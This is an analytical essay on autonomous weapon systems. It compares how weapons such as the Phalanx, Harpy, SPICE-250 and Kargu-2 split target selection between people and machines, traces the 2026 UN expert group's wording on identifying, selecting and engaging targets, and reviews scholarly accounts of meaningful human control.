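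An anti-vehicle mine is the simplest case. People set the category of target by choosing where to lay the mine and how much pressure triggers it. Nobody looks for a particular vehicle, because the vehicle comes to the mine. Sari does not count this as target selection, because mines typically react to whatever sets them off, without applying discriminating criteria or choosing between targets.

Sari is right that a mine does not search, but a pressure threshold is still a criterion, if a crude one. Other mines use more sophisticated criteria. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, which participants at the ICRC's meeting discussed, is tethered to the seabed and detects submarines by sound. It compares what it detects with stored signatures and launches a torpedo when it finds a match. Its owners cannot communicate with it once it is in place. It divides tasks between people and the machine more like a searching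 drone than like a mine under a road.

Once its crew has switched it on, the Phalanx ship defence gun searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all on its own. The crew supervises and can stop it. According to Hayir, the radar looks for objects moving within a preset range of speeds, and software determines whether to engage them and in what order. The gun therefore selects targets even in the narrow sense, because it ranks several threats. The British government told the UN talks in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets but does not select them by its own reasoning, whereas Hayir counts it as an AWS. They disagree more about what selecting requires than about how the gun works.

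A profile based largely on movement is quick to check, but it does not establish what the object is. Hayir mentions a case where a Phalanx on a US warship misidentified a target and caused friendly fire. C-RAM, which protects military bases against rockets and mortars, shows one way to reduce this risk. A speaker told the ICRC's meeting that operators constantly supply its computer with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which it uses to work out where it may fire. This safeguard depends on the flight paths being correct. Rounds that miss also destroy themselves. The speaker knew of no reported incidents of harm to civilians in 11 years.

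An anti-radiation missile, such as the US-made HARM, homes in on the signals that a radar emits. When a crew fires it at an air defence radar that they have already located and chosen to strike, the missile's sensor only helps it hit that radar accurately. Sari therefore classes this use as involving no target selection by the machine. That classification depends on how the crew uses the missile as well as on the missile itself. If the crew instead allows it to attack any radar of a certain type within an area, the missile starts to do the finding. Some missiles also lock on to a target after launch, and their operators expect them to find the object that the operators intend to strike.

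The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, is designed to find and attack radars without human confirmation. Before launch, its users specify a search area and a category of target, which they define with a library of signals from hostile air defence radars. They do not need to know where a radar is or whether the area contains one. The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours. If it detects a signal that matches the library, it dives at the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting before impact.

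Sari places the Harpy at the conservative end of the range because it recognises air defence radars by the signals they emit, and emitting such signals is what makes an object an air defence radar. A matching signal therefore leaves little doubt that the weapon has found one. This seems right about the type of object, but the signal does not show who is operating the radar, which could matter if both sides, or a neutral neighbour, own the same model.

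The SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael, has to recognise objects by their appearance. Rafael announced automatic target recognition for it in 2019. According to the company, the software learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then compares this with images from the weapon's sensor during the approach. In standard use, the pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon before releasing it. The weapon then homes in on that target, with or without supervision. The pilot has therefore already found the object and committed to the strike, and the software only has to recognise the target the pilot assigned.

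Rafael said in 2019 that if the weapon cannot find that target, users could decide through their own policies and rules of engagement whether it may attack another. It also said that a later upgrade might let the weapon choose the second target automatically. The operator can therefore change the weapon from one kind to the other without changing much of the hardware.

Sari uses this possibility to imagine a wider version of the SPICE-250. Users would send it to search an area for, say, mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns, without knowing where any of them were. It would find, classify and rank them, divide its attack among them and track each one until impact. The real SPICE-250 does not do this in standard use, but the imagined version would do much more than the Harpy does, and would depend on weaker evidence. A vehicle's outline is only an indirect sign that it is a self-propelled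 gun, and a decoy or an unusual civilian vehicle might have a similar outline.

Attack drones with automatic terminal guidance raise the same question on a smaller scale. The vehicle the pilot picked may disappear under trees. If the software then follows the next similar vehicle to come out, it has found its own target, whatever the pilot intended. Classifying such a drone requires knowing how its software behaves when it loses sight of the target.

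### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People most often cite the Turkish Kargu-2 as a weapon that has already carried out the whole process from detection to attack by itself. It is a small loitering munition with rotors, made by the state-owned company STM. Hayir reports that it carries up to 1.3 kg, can circle for half an hour and can return if it does not attack. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that it had been used against retreating forces in Libya a year earlier, and described the weapon as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

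This phrase describes what the weapon can do. A force could have such a weapon and still require an operator to approve each strike, so the phrase alone does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked anyone by itself. Hayir reads the panel as reporting a fully autonomous attack, but notes that people dispute whether the weapon was used in its autonomous mode. Sari adds that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not show that the weapon developed and validated its own targets on board. This is true, but the standard is high, and the Harpy would not meet it either. The phrase also does not establish whether the Kargu-2 found particular targets and struck them without approval, which would be more useful to know.

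STM's statements about the Kargu conflict. The company says on its website that the operator fully performs the strike, and its chief executive said that the weapon attacks only after the operator confirms the target. But in a promotional video, STM advertises both autonomous and manual modes and says that the weapon can fire and forget once someone has entered the target's coordinates. Hayir concludes that the Kargu can recognise and engage targets autonomously and is therefore an AWS, regardless of how it was used in Libya.

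The coordinates are poor evidence that the weapon selects its own targets, since someone has to enter them. The advertised autonomous mode, together with the weapon's automatic target recognition, is better evidence, but the advertisement does not show how well the mode works or whether any force has relied on it.

The table compares these weapons. "People" includes commanders, programmers and operators.

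| Weapon and use | Who sets the category | Who finds the particular object | Who commits to the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | People, by choosing the trigger and the place | Nobody; the vehicle comes to the mine | The trigger |
| Phalanx | People, through settings such as the range of speeds | The gun's radar and software | The software, unless the crew stops it |
| Anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar | People | People | The crew that fires it |
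| Harpy | People, through the library of radar signals | The weapon | The weapon, after a match |
| SPICE-250 in standard use | People | The pilot; the software recognises the assigned target | The pilot |
| Wider version of the SPICE-250 imagined by Sari | People | The weapon | The weapon, after ranking the targets |
| Drone with automatic terminal guidance | The pilot | The pilot, unless the software switches to another object | The pilot, with the same exception |
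| Kargu-2 in Libya | Not established | Not established | Not established; STM says that an operator must confirm each strike |

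## What have states agreed about the critical functions, and what did they leave open?

In September 2026 the GGE agreed by consensus to characterize a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating it (paragraph 25 of its report). A weapon can still fit this description if a human sets the category of target in advance, but not if a human determines the specific target or specific group of targets. The group did not agree on what "identify" and "select" mean, so two states can accept the paragraph and still disagree about whether a Phalanx gun is a LAWS.

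The group's other provisions apply only to weapons that fit the description. In a paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the description the foundation for everything that follows and asked states not to weaken it or reduce its scope.

### National definitions

The United States classifies weapons by whether an operator has selected the targets. Its Directive 3000.09, in the January 2023 version that Sari still cited in 2026, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets by itself after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant by its users to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Neither definition contains the word "identify".

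The American definition of an AWS is fairly broad, but the United States does not treat autonomy in targeting as a reason to prohibit a weapon. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the talks, describes the directive as a deliberate decision to permit weapons that make programmed "decisions" about targeting. It adds that armed forces have already used autonomy sensibly to identify and select targets, and that the machine need not judge whether a target is a military objective.

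In its 2018 statement about the Phalanx, the United Kingdom distinguished between detecting a target from parameters the controller has specified and selecting one by the weapon's own reasoning. According to Sari, Britain thought engineers could automate detection without much moral or legal difficulty, but did not assume the same of selection. Under this distinction, hardly any existing weapon selects its targets, because nearly all follow parameters that people have set. A state that accepts the distinction could support strict rules on autonomous selection without giving up any weapon it owns.

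China's criteria were narrower still. Its 2018 position paper for the talks listed five characteristics of LAWS: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The Phalanx doesn't meet these criteria because its crew can switch it off, and neither does the Harpy, which attacks only radars with particular signals. A weapon that met all five would be of little use to an army, and the rule of distinction would already forbid its use.

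These states were using the same words for very different sets of weapons. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the group, the United States warned that some delegations might be using one term to mean different things, and others different terms to mean the same thing.

### The group's changing wording

The GGE reached its first agreed conclusion on the functions in 2019, when it named autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target" as an essential characteristic of the systems under discussion. The conclusion covered only that characteristic. In 2023, a group of states submitted draft articles that joined the three functions with "and" in the preamble but with "or" in one of the articles.

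From 2024 the group worked on a single "rolling text", which its Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised as the talks went on. Sari traces how the verbs changed:

| Date | Functions in the text |
|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
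| May 2025 | "select and engage" |
| 5 September 2025 | "identify, select and engage", with a definition of identification |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage", with no definition |
| June 2026 | the same three verbs, with an exclusion for targets that people have determined |

The August 2024 text included words about support that could have covered systems that only help with an attack, perhaps including decision-support software. The November text omitted those words and introduced "and/or". Delegations spent much of the next session arguing about exactly what "identify" and "select" mean.

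In May 2025 the Chair tried to end this argument by deleting "identify". He reasoned that a weapon usually has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" already includes identification. Many delegations liked the shorter text because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could make it harder to distinguish LAWS from weapons the group was not discussing.

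At the September 2025 session, the ICRC proposed restoring "identify" and defining it. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports that delegations discussed the proposal on Friday, the last day. Under the definition, a system identifies when it scans its surroundings and finds that a person or object fits a target profile set in advance. The proposal also stated that a weapon could still be a LAWS even if a human had set its targets or the parameters of its target profile. This was a reversal for the ICRC, which had treated identification as part of selection for years. But the proposal makes sense as a compromise, because it would restore the word for states that regarded identification as a separate phase, while the definition would keep them from reading too much into it.

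The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS kept the three verbs but did not define any of them. It also kept a short clause under which a system can be a LAWS even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The Chair's background paper had acknowledged "multiple versions of identification" in the discussion, and the text can be read as referring to any of them.

At the March 2026 session, some delegations warned that the clause on parameters would extend the description to fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces already use lawfully. On 5 March the Chair added an exclusion for cases where a person chooses the specific target. By June the exclusion covered any attack whose planners, commanders or operators determine the "specific target or group of targets".

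### What depends on "and" or "or"

Suppose the crew of a ship fires a missile at a particular enemy vessel. In the last seconds of flight, the missile finds the vessel with its own radar and steers into it. The crew has selected the target, but the missile recognises it and carries out the attack. The missile would be an AWS if autonomy in any one function were enough, but not if a weapon had to perform all the functions by itself, because it does not select the target.

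Delegations that wanted "and" were worried about weapons like this. According to the Chair's summary of the first 2025 session, which Sari quotes, they wanted to avoid prohibiting or regulating weapons that forces already use in accordance with IHL and that the delegations did not consider LAWS. They also cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although it uses "or".

Delegations that wanted to keep "and/or" feared loopholes. If the definition covers only weapons that perform every listed function without a person, an army can avoid it by giving a person one small task. Software might find, classify and rank the targets while an operator approves each one without really examining it. If selecting means giving the final approval, the operator selects the target and the weapon is not an autonomous weapon system, even though the software has done nearly all the work.

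Neither "and" nor "or" resolves both worries, because "and" excludes both the missile and the weapon with the inattentive operator, while "or" includes them both. The November 2024 wording was a partial compromise because it required the system to engage the target but only to identify or select it. Sari writes that no wording put to the group ever made engagement optional, but the 2019 conclusion did if read literally, since autonomy in identification alone would satisfy it.

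On its face, "and" prevailed. In return, supporters of a broad description gained later texts which state expressly that a weapon still fits the description even if people set the category of target.

### The final session

The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026. A paper of that date, listed by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2026), gives the Chair's suggestions on paragraph 25 alone. Delegations argued over single words. The United States wanted "a human being" in place of "a human", and South Korea agreed. Ireland warned that it was futile to try to write a watertight characterization before negotiations had begun, according to a speech-recognition transcript of the debate (United Nations, 2026).

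On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft of the report and asked delegations not to discuss paragraph 25 yet, because he was still thinking about it. The next day he put the text on a screen and read out the understandings that he said the group had worked from. He then suspended the meeting and stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets delegates continue past a deadline. The group adopted the report that night. Its official date is 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

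### Capability

The Chair first explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them in the description, so the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function are irrelevant. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Earlier in the week, Ireland had opposed a reference to design, arguing that it would create another loophole.

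The choice matters for weapons with more than one mode. For example, a pilot may normally steer a drone and fire its weapon by radio, but the drone may also be able to search for vehicles and attack them by itself if it loses the link. Its owner could have argued under a test of design or primary function that the drone is not a LAWS, because its primary function is remote attack. Paragraph 25's description covers the drone because of what it can do. The US directive is more lenient toward such a drone, because whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on what its users intend it to engage.

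The capability can be spread across several machines. The June text described a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". For example, a drone might find a tank, software on the ground might match it to a target profile, and a gun several kilometres away might fire automatically. Together they perform all three functions, although no single part does. The United States proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with a different phrase, a change that South Korea took to be only a clarification. New Zealand was flexible about the wording as long as the text covered weapons and components that work together in this way.

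"Engage" has been much less disputed than the other two verbs, since all participants understand it as applying force to the target. They disagreed about whether that force had to be lethal. The May 2025 text defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person, but the Chair removed the definition that September. In the final week, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the opening of paragraph 25. Panama objected to covering only weapons that kill, because IHL also protects civilians against injury and protects civilian objects. Under sub-paragraph B of the December 2025 text, a weapon could be a LAWS even if someone used it to injure people or destroy objects, and Ireland and others thought South Korea's addition would upset that compromise.

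InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, renders the adopted wording as weapons that strike a target with the use of force. The Chair's statement is also consistent with a phrase like this, since he said that "is capable of" applies to "the manner of engagement", among other things. By his explanation, classification depends on the kind of force a system can apply, so a system with the relevant capability remains a LAWS even when its user sends it against an empty radar station.

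### Individual targets and groups

Most of the debate in the final week concerned the exclusion in sub-paragraph A. The June text excluded a system when personnel determine the specific target "or group of targets". The Chair proposed "specific group of targets". Several delegations and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets".

Bangladesh explained that "a specific group of targets" might allow the system to find individual targets within a broader category, while "a group of specific targets" would mean that a human had determined each member. Colombia and Panama supported the second wording, and New Zealand thought it could be a helpful clarification. Spain would accept the extra word "specific" only where the Chair had put it.

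The Chair's order prevailed, but he explained that a specific group is one the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. He distinguished this from a category or class within which the system determines what to attack, and said that a weapon that attacks members of such a category remains a LAWS.

Whether a weapon described by the US think tank CNAS (2021) counts as a LAWS depends on the word order. The Army Tactical Missile System was to carry six submunitions, called Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology, to ranges of 190 miles. Operators would choose a group of enemy vehicles, and each submunition would then search for an armoured vehicle within that group and attack it without human intervention. The weapon would probably be a LAWS under the wording "group of specific targets", unless someone had chosen each vehicle beforehand. It would not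 be a LAWS under the Chair's wording and explanation. The American directive, which also refers to specific target groups, would class it as semi-autonomous.

The line between a formation and a category is fairly clear at the extremes. "The column our drone is watching on that road" is a specific group, and "tanks of this type anywhere in the district" is a category. "All armoured vehicles in that valley" could be either. The best test is probably whether the personnel have found the particular vehicles or only expect some to be there. Even if they have found them, a bus may have joined the column by the time the submunitions arrive, so the people who determined the group may not know everything in it.

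Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a specific target or group degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed addressing this by adding a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Ireland, Nigeria and Panama were among the states that reacted favourably. The Chair's recorded explanation contains no time limit. It therefore seems that a state could send a loitering weapon after a column that someone saw two hours earlier and still maintain that personnel had determined the group.

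IHL applies to every weapon, so such an attack can still be unlawful even though it falls outside paragraph 25. New Zealand said states should read the exclusion narrowly and not treat the excluded systems or uses as exempt from relevant safeguards. But the measures the group drafted specifically for LAWS would not apply to those systems or uses.

### How firm the agreement is

The Chair's explanations are useful evidence of what the group meant, but they are not part of the paragraph. After reading them out, he asked whether anyone wished to speak, and only Türkiye did. Its delegate said he would not talk about paragraph 25, but later in the same statement he recorded Türkiye's understanding that the characterization is descriptive and does not prejudice future understandings.

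Paragraph 25 supports his last point. In the December 2025 draft, sub-paragraph C left open both a later change to the description and the possible exclusion of certain types of system. A state that dislikes how the description applies to one of its weapons can therefore ask for an exemption if negotiations on an instrument begin.

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down", and Reuters reported that one rights group thought the definition was weaker too. The exclusion for groups narrowed the definition, but the rejection of tests based on design and primary function kept it broad.

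The Chair explained "is capable of" and "specific group of targets" but not "identify", "select" or "engage", and the drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 did not define these verbs either. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?". States do seem to have reached consensus on using at least "identify" and "select" without agreeing on what they mean.

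### Four weapons under three definitions

The table applies three descriptions to weapons whose workings are familiar: the 2019 wording, treated as if it were a definition; the US directive; and paragraph 25 with the Chair's explanations.

| Weapon and use | 2019 wording | US directive | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Yes, if setting off the charge counts as engaging | No; the US policy leaves out mines | Doubtful |
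| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless "select" requires the weapon's own reasoning |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless "identify" means a legal judgement |
| SPICE-250 with a target the pilot has assigned | Yes, if recognising that target counts as identifying | No | No, at least in this use |
| SPICE-250 with the possible upgrade to choose a second target automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Harpy fits paragraph 25 best, since the Chair's explanation of a category describes the Harpy's library of radar signals almost exactly. The only plausible argument that the paragraph excludes it depends on the meaning of "identify". Some delegations welcomed the return of that verb in 2026 because it strengthened the link with IHL, especially the principle of distinction. Sari takes them to mean identification in the legal sense, which is classifying something as a military objective. No existing weapon,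 including the Harpy, does this, so on this reading paragraph 25 would describe nothing that exists. This is a good reason to reject the reading, and the ICRC's definition would have ruled it out.

The Phalanx is a more awkward case because of the position Britain took in 2018. Britain had pointed out that the controller specifies the gun's parameters, but this no longer shows that the gun is not a LAWS, since under sub-paragraph A a weapon can be one even if people have set the characteristics of its targets. Nor does the crew's power to stop the gun, because a gun that can complete an attack while its crew only watches is capable of acting without intervention. Britain could still maintain that following parameters is not selecting. In a United Nations transcript from the week after the session, the British delegate warmly welcomed the report and did not return to the question. On 3 September,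 according to another United Nations (2026) transcript, the United Kingdom had predicted that the text would lead lawyers and engineers to discuss the principles behind it.

China also welcomed the report, without mentioning its own five criteria. Paragraph 25 does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn, so China joined a consensus on a much broader description than its own. It may have changed its view, or it may be relying on the possibility of later exclusions. Russia welcomed the report while repeating that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, so states could evidently agree on what LAWS are without agreeing that anything should be done about them.

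Mines are hard to classify because the answer depends on how much a machine must do to count as identifying and selecting a target. Sari does not count a pressure trigger's response as selection. The group has also treated mines and booby-traps as a matter for Amended Protocol II of the CCW. But this is an understanding about the purpose of the talks, and the December 2025 draft did not exclude mines by name. Amended Protocol II also deals mainly with mines on land, while the CAPTOR naval mine, which stores submarine signatures, appears to perform all three functions.

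The opening words of paragraph 25 depend on what a system is capable of, whereas the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. The SPICE-250 with the automatic upgrade shows the tension between the two. If a pilot assigns the bomb a target and switches the automatic choice off, personnel have determined the specific target and the exclusion seems to apply. If the pilot leaves the automatic choice on, the same bomb may go on to choose a target for itself, and it is a LAWS. Its classification would then depend on how it is used and could change from one flight to the next.

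This may work for rules on attacks, but it is less suitable for rules on developing and buying weapons. Before a weapon's first flight, no personnel have determined any target, so there is only its capability to judge by. It would be reasonable to apply the description to the weapon itself at that stage and to consider the exclusion only for particular attacks. The Chair said only that states should read the two sentences of sub-paragraph A together and consistently.

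### Sari's alternative and its difficulties

Sari, who worked from the June text before the final session, thinks the choice between "and" and "or" matters less than the delegations supposed. Putting "or" between "identify" and "select" assumes that a person could perform one function entirely and leave the other entirely to the machine, but Sari holds that people and machines share both.

Sari tests this assumption against two cases. In the first, people choose all the targets and the machine identifies and engages them. The targets are then preselected, so the exclusion applies. In the second, people do all the identifying and the machine selects and engages. A planned operation would then need a constant exchange between people who establish the facts and a machine that makes the decisions, which Sari considers neither efficient nor prudent. In a fast operation, the machine would only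 apply preset criteria to objects that people had already identified, which again amounts to attacking preselected targets. On this argument, using "or" in the definition adds no weapon that belongs there.

Sari would therefore return to "select and engage", understand selection in the wide sense, and ask how people and the system divide the work. The advantage is that an engineer or an officer can answer this question from facts about a particular weapon, whereas the dispute over the British position is largely about the meaning of a word.

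But the states that rejected the short formula in 2025 had a reasonable concern. Selection in the wide sense includes detection and tracking, which a homing missile also performs, so the short formula needs an exclusion to keep such missiles out. Sari relies on the one in the June text. What the definition covers then depends mostly on the exclusion, and the dispute moves to its unclear words, "determine" and "group".

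The division of labour between people and machines is also a matter of degree, but a lawyer applying an instrument needs to know whether a given weapon falls under it. There could be dozens of arrangements between the Harpy and the assigned SPICE-250, with people doing slightly more or less in each. Sari's question is a good way to describe them, but it does not establish how much the machine must do before the rules apply. Some critics would stop looking for a boundary altogether. Sari cites a 2024 doctoral thesis by Yasmin Afina, who objects that the focus on LAWS is too narrow because other military uses of AI raise as many legal questions about targeting.

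Sari's proposal is least convincing on the inattentive operator. Sari believes that the wide sense of selection closes this loophole, because approval is then only a small part of selecting. But an operator who gives approval still performs that part, so a weapon that waits for approval does not complete the selection without intervention. To close the loophole, a definition would also need a rule that trivial contributions do not count, like the one the ICRC proposed in 2024.

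The nearest equivalent in paragraph 25 is "determine". When the Chair spoke of a group that the personnel "have themselves determined", he implied that they must do more than accept whatever the machine proposes. But he was explaining what a group is, and did not say how much an operator must know or consider before pressing the button counts as determining the target.

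## What would make human control meaningful?

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy and law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. Scholars have since proposed several sets of conditions for such control. None of them counts pressing a button without knowing why as meaningful control, but they differ on more ordinary cases, such as when a well-informed commander launches a weapon that then searches a district for two hours.

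### The button and the light

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a response to the British government. A defence minister had just told parliament that weapon systems would "always be under human control", but the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was less strict. It described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting such an aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if its users could show that the system assessed the legal principles properly.

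The group Article 36 argued that somebody sets the parameters of every weapon's mission, so a promise of human control excludes very little unless it specifies how much control is required. It wanted the people responsible for an attack to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, to start the attack by a positive action, and to be accountable for the outcome. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2001–02 article on future warfare, but credit Article 36 with making it central to the discussion.

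Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) illustrated the group's demand with two extreme cases. In one, a weapon roams at will and kills people without reporting back to an operator. In the other, a person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. No state is likely to defend the roaming weapon, but the person at the button is formally in the loop, so a rule that required only a human action before each strike would permit the second case. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) therefore starts from the premises that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control in substance.

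*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on information from sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot has meaningful control. Presumably this is because the pilot, unlike the person at the button, understands what the sensors measure and what the missile will do, and has some reason to believe that the aircraft is hostile. If that is right, a person can have meaningful control even when all the information comes from a machine.

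Article 36's original phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", but people soon dropped the last three words. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) pointed out in 2014 that the shortened phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. Human Rights Watch (2016) took it to mean control over the critical functions. The choice affects existing weapons, because a ship's crew using a Phalanx gun may control the attack without controlling how the gun selects its targets.

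Article 36 (2014) focused on individual attacks because commanders must make legal judgements about attacks. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at the CCW meeting that year.

### What the user has to know

Roff and Moyes propose four conditions. Moyes, who ran Article 36, explained them in a background paper for the same CCW meeting, Article 36 (2016):

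- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology: the weapon responds as its users expect, seldom fails, does little harm when it does fail, and works in a way its users can understand.
- Accurate information: the user knows what the commander wants to achieve, what the weapon will treat as a target, what kind of force it will apply, and what else is in the area.
- Timely human action: a person decides to activate the weapon while this information is still fresh, and can intervene in time if the weapon operates for long.
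- Accountability: the commander answers for the attack, and those who produce the weapon, maintain it and supply the information answer for their part.

Like the ICRC, Moyes thinks a larger area and a longer period of operation make the results less predictable, and he concludes that they reduce control. He adds that the commander's intentions may change during that period. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land, so comparing areas by size is only useful between environments of similar complexity.

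Article 36 had earlier applied this reasoning to sensor-fused weapons, munitions that search a small area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. The person who fires one chooses where it searches, but a tractor or a school bus there could also match. The group complained that neither manufacturers nor armed forces had published which civilian objects fit the weapons' target profiles.

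These conditions would forbid any weapon whose operator simply presses a button when a light comes on, any weapon that its users cannot understand, and any weapon that moves from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Beyond that, they are more a way to measure human control than a rule about how much is required. Moyes writes that each condition needs a test for whether it has been sufficiently met, and he leaves it to states to set those tests.

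Horowitz and Scharre, who wrote for the think tank CNAS, took a different route. They examined what advocates of the phrase had asked for and how people use weapons today, and derived three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

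On this account, a force may not use a weapon it has barely tested, or give one to people who do not know what it does. But an ordinary homing missile would easily satisfy the three components, which do not include a chance to intervene after launch. Roff and Moyes think such a chance may be necessary for weapons that operate for a long time.

One weakness of deriving the standard from current practice is that weapons already in use will tend to meet it. CNAS (2015) was fairly candid about this, telling the April 2015 CCW meeting that its points help explain how people control non-autonomous weapons but do not show whether states should adopt the concept.

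### Whether the weapon responds to reasons

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child is in control in this sense, even if no child appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a single mind to a system of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

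The "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If the presence of a bus is a good reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire when there is a bus. It does not matter whether an operator or software makes this happen.

The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system underst
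 what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Unlike the other two, this account does not treat an operator's involvement as valuable in itself. A weapon that nobody can recall could be under meaningful control if it reliably behaved as its users had good reason to want. Having an operator at the controls would not be enough if the operator reacted too slowly or the screen did not show the facts that mattered. The account would forbid weapons that cannot respond to something morally important, such as a soldier's surrender, and weapons that nobody involved adequately understands.

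The main difficulty is establishing in advance that a system tracks reasons. Engineers can test whether a weapon recognises a bus, but the reasons that matter in war are varied and often depend on what people intend. A state could also claim that its software tracks reasons and refuse to let anyone inspect it. The account is probably a better guide for designers than a basis for a treaty that suspicious governments have to enforce against one another.

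### Three jobs for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, identify three roles a person would have to fill to meet the objections to autonomous weapons. The person must act as a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from harming civilians, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

A person could serve as a fail-safe even if machines made fewer errors than people overall, because the person could catch some of the errors the machines did make. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles under adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately look for inputs that fool the software. A person would hardly ever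 make such mistakes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control to discuss the role of responsibility. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and not otherwise. The less a commander knows about the battlefield, the harder it is to tell which situations are relevantly similar. After a disaster, the commander could plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it, and perhaps nobody would be criminally responsible.

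Susanne Burri, whom they also discuss, replies that a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where the conditions for permissible harm are clearly present, and that a commander who launches one anywhere else is responsible for doing so. This seems right about reckless launches, but it does not address cases where a commander's reasonable prediction turns out to be wrong, which can happen with any weapon.

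Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single amount of control suits every weapon. They use five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- Level 1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- Level 2: a program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack.
- Level 3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- Level 4: a program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can abort.
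- Level 5: a program selects and attacks targets according to the mission's goals, without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree to exceptions through "if-then" rules that specify the mission, its location and how the weapon works. For example, level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Level 4 may be enough for guns that defend a site against incoming rockets. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, so they are reasons to use levels 1 and 2.

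Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits of time and space are so tight that every targeting decision reliably traces back to the operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a salvo that an operator sends against one particular line of tanks as level 1, even if the missiles find their own way and divide the tanks among themselves.

By contrast, they object to a mode in which the British Brimstone missile searches a designated area for tanks, because no person has chosen which tank to attack. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person choose the target, because the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow the autonomous mode.

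This is the strictest of the four accounts, and the only one that gives a definite answer for most weapons. It forbids whatever states have not agreed to permit. However, levels 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart in practice. If a program finds only one possible target, choosing it and approving it are the same act. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly deal with this by requiring training, as well as software that presents information intelligibly and can explain its suggestions. They conceded in 2019 that most deep neural networks could not meet these requirements.

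### Two hours over a busy road

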